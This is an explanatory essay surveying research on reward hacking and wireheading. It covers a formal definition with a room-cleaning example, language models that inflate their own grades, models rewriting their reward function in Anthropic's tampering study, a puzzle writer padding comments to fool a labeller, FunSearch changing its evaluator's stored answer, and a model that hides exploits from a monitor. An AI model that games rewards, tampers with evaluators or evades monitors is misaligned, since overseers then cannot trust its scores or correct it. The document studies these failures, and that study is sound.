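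An ideal reward maximiser that knew the game would have built the real table, because doing so leads to more reward in total. The trained agent found a small reward early and got stuck on it, which fits the theory as poorly as overlooking a profitable exploit would. A version trained only on the first few minutes of people's games, when they make a lot of tables, didn't get stuck. The researchers attributed this to a stronger habit of making tables properly.

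### A definition without motives

Joar Skalse and three colleagues avoided the question of what agents want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

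where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the totals that a policy can expect under each reward. It doesn't matter whether any agent would ever switch from one policy to the other, or why.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two has a higher true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking of any two fixed sets of rooms, but it can if the robot may also act at random. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom on a random one day in ten averages 1.1 by both measures. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen every day scores 1 by the proxy and 2 by the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

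Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. For any finite set of policies that aren't all alike, some imperfect proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges that its definition of an unhackable reward is arguably too strict. The definition rules out a proxy if the proxy reward can ever rise while the true reward falls, even if the fall is tiny or no training run would reach it. Training on a hackable reward therefore may not lead to hacking. On how often hacking happens, the paper cites a 2022 experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that training led to hacking in five. Unlike the anecdotes,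 this result gives a rate, although the experimenters chose the flaws.

Most of their examples are collected accidents, such as the boat, the hovering hand, the circuit that became a radio, and those in the list by Krakovna and her colleagues. They also cite theoretical work, including Dewey, the corrupt-reward MDP, REALab and the 2021 paper on reward tampering, and call the two rewards in the corrupt-reward MDP exactly analogous to their own. They do not cite Ring and Orseau, Hibbard, Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper, the evolutionary anecdotes or "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They evidently drew on later work that had already connected specification gaming with wireheading, rather than on the original wireheading papers.

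Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and doubt that the line between tampering and gaming is sharp. If the environment's state records the effects of tampering, a reward function can in principle forbid it. Another version of their paper is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, so the formal definition didn't settle the vocabulary. Later researchers have mostly kept the older term, "reward hacking". For example, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues for it.

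### Language models that grade themselves

David Africa and Hans Ting started from wireheading theory, including Ring and Orseau's paper. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they consider an agent that can always forge the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Forging forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly for one step and then forging is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

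$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

so even one honest step is a loss. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that forgery is always available and always works.

To test it, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the first condition, the model graded its own answer between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside score. In the third, it gave no grade.

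When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score was about 0.05. Without self-grading, the outside score was about 0.20. The gap between grade and outside score averaged 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. But the models also overrated their summaries by 0.55 when the grade had no effect on reward, so control of the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the 0.55 may come from the outside score, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can be low for a good summary that uses different words. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but got about 75% of the answers right.

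The result doesn't favor either Turner or the theorists, because both would expect it. The models' grades presumably varied from round to round, and training made the higher ones more likely. It also reinforced whatever summary came with a high grade, so nothing kept the summaries good. No model had to work out that a forged grade would raise its reward. The exploit was also there by design, like the bucket in the tomato-watering grid.

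Anthropic ran a harder test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), whose subtitle uses the theorists' term "reward-tampering". The researchers trained models on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave them the chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Even this low rate is a problem for the simplest form of Turner's argument, because the training had never rewarded that act. A language model is trained on text about rewards and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so it can try an exploit that a robot learning from scratch would be very unlikely to find. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which is about how training on human feedback can amplify a model's biases, cites both this experiment and the 2021 paper on reward tampering, so the theory has reached at least some researchers who work on language models.

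Other cases arose without anyone trying to produce them. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, which was meant to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required. In a run that began with only three puzzles, the writer started adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code. The labeller copied these lists into its labels, and the archive filled up. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller. The comments corrupted the labeller's input, but the writer may not have been trying to deceive it. The writer had been told which skills to aim for, and claiming them was easier than writing a puzzle that needed them.

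The FunSearch program went further because it changed the correct answer in its evaluator's memory, which was the standard for scoring it. Researchers came across it during ordinary research, not in a test for wireheading. But FunSearch selects among programs without changing the language model that writes them, so this isn't evidence that a trained agent learns to want reward.

Reports on the largest models mostly describe reward hacking in the broad sense. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers have reported reward hacking in their own documents on recent frontier models, and defines it as behaviour that earns high reward against the developer's intent, which covers both gaming and tampering. The paper also tested penalising a model whenever a monitor caught it exploiting a loophole. The model stopped using the exploits that the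 monitor could detect but kept learning the ones that the monitor missed.
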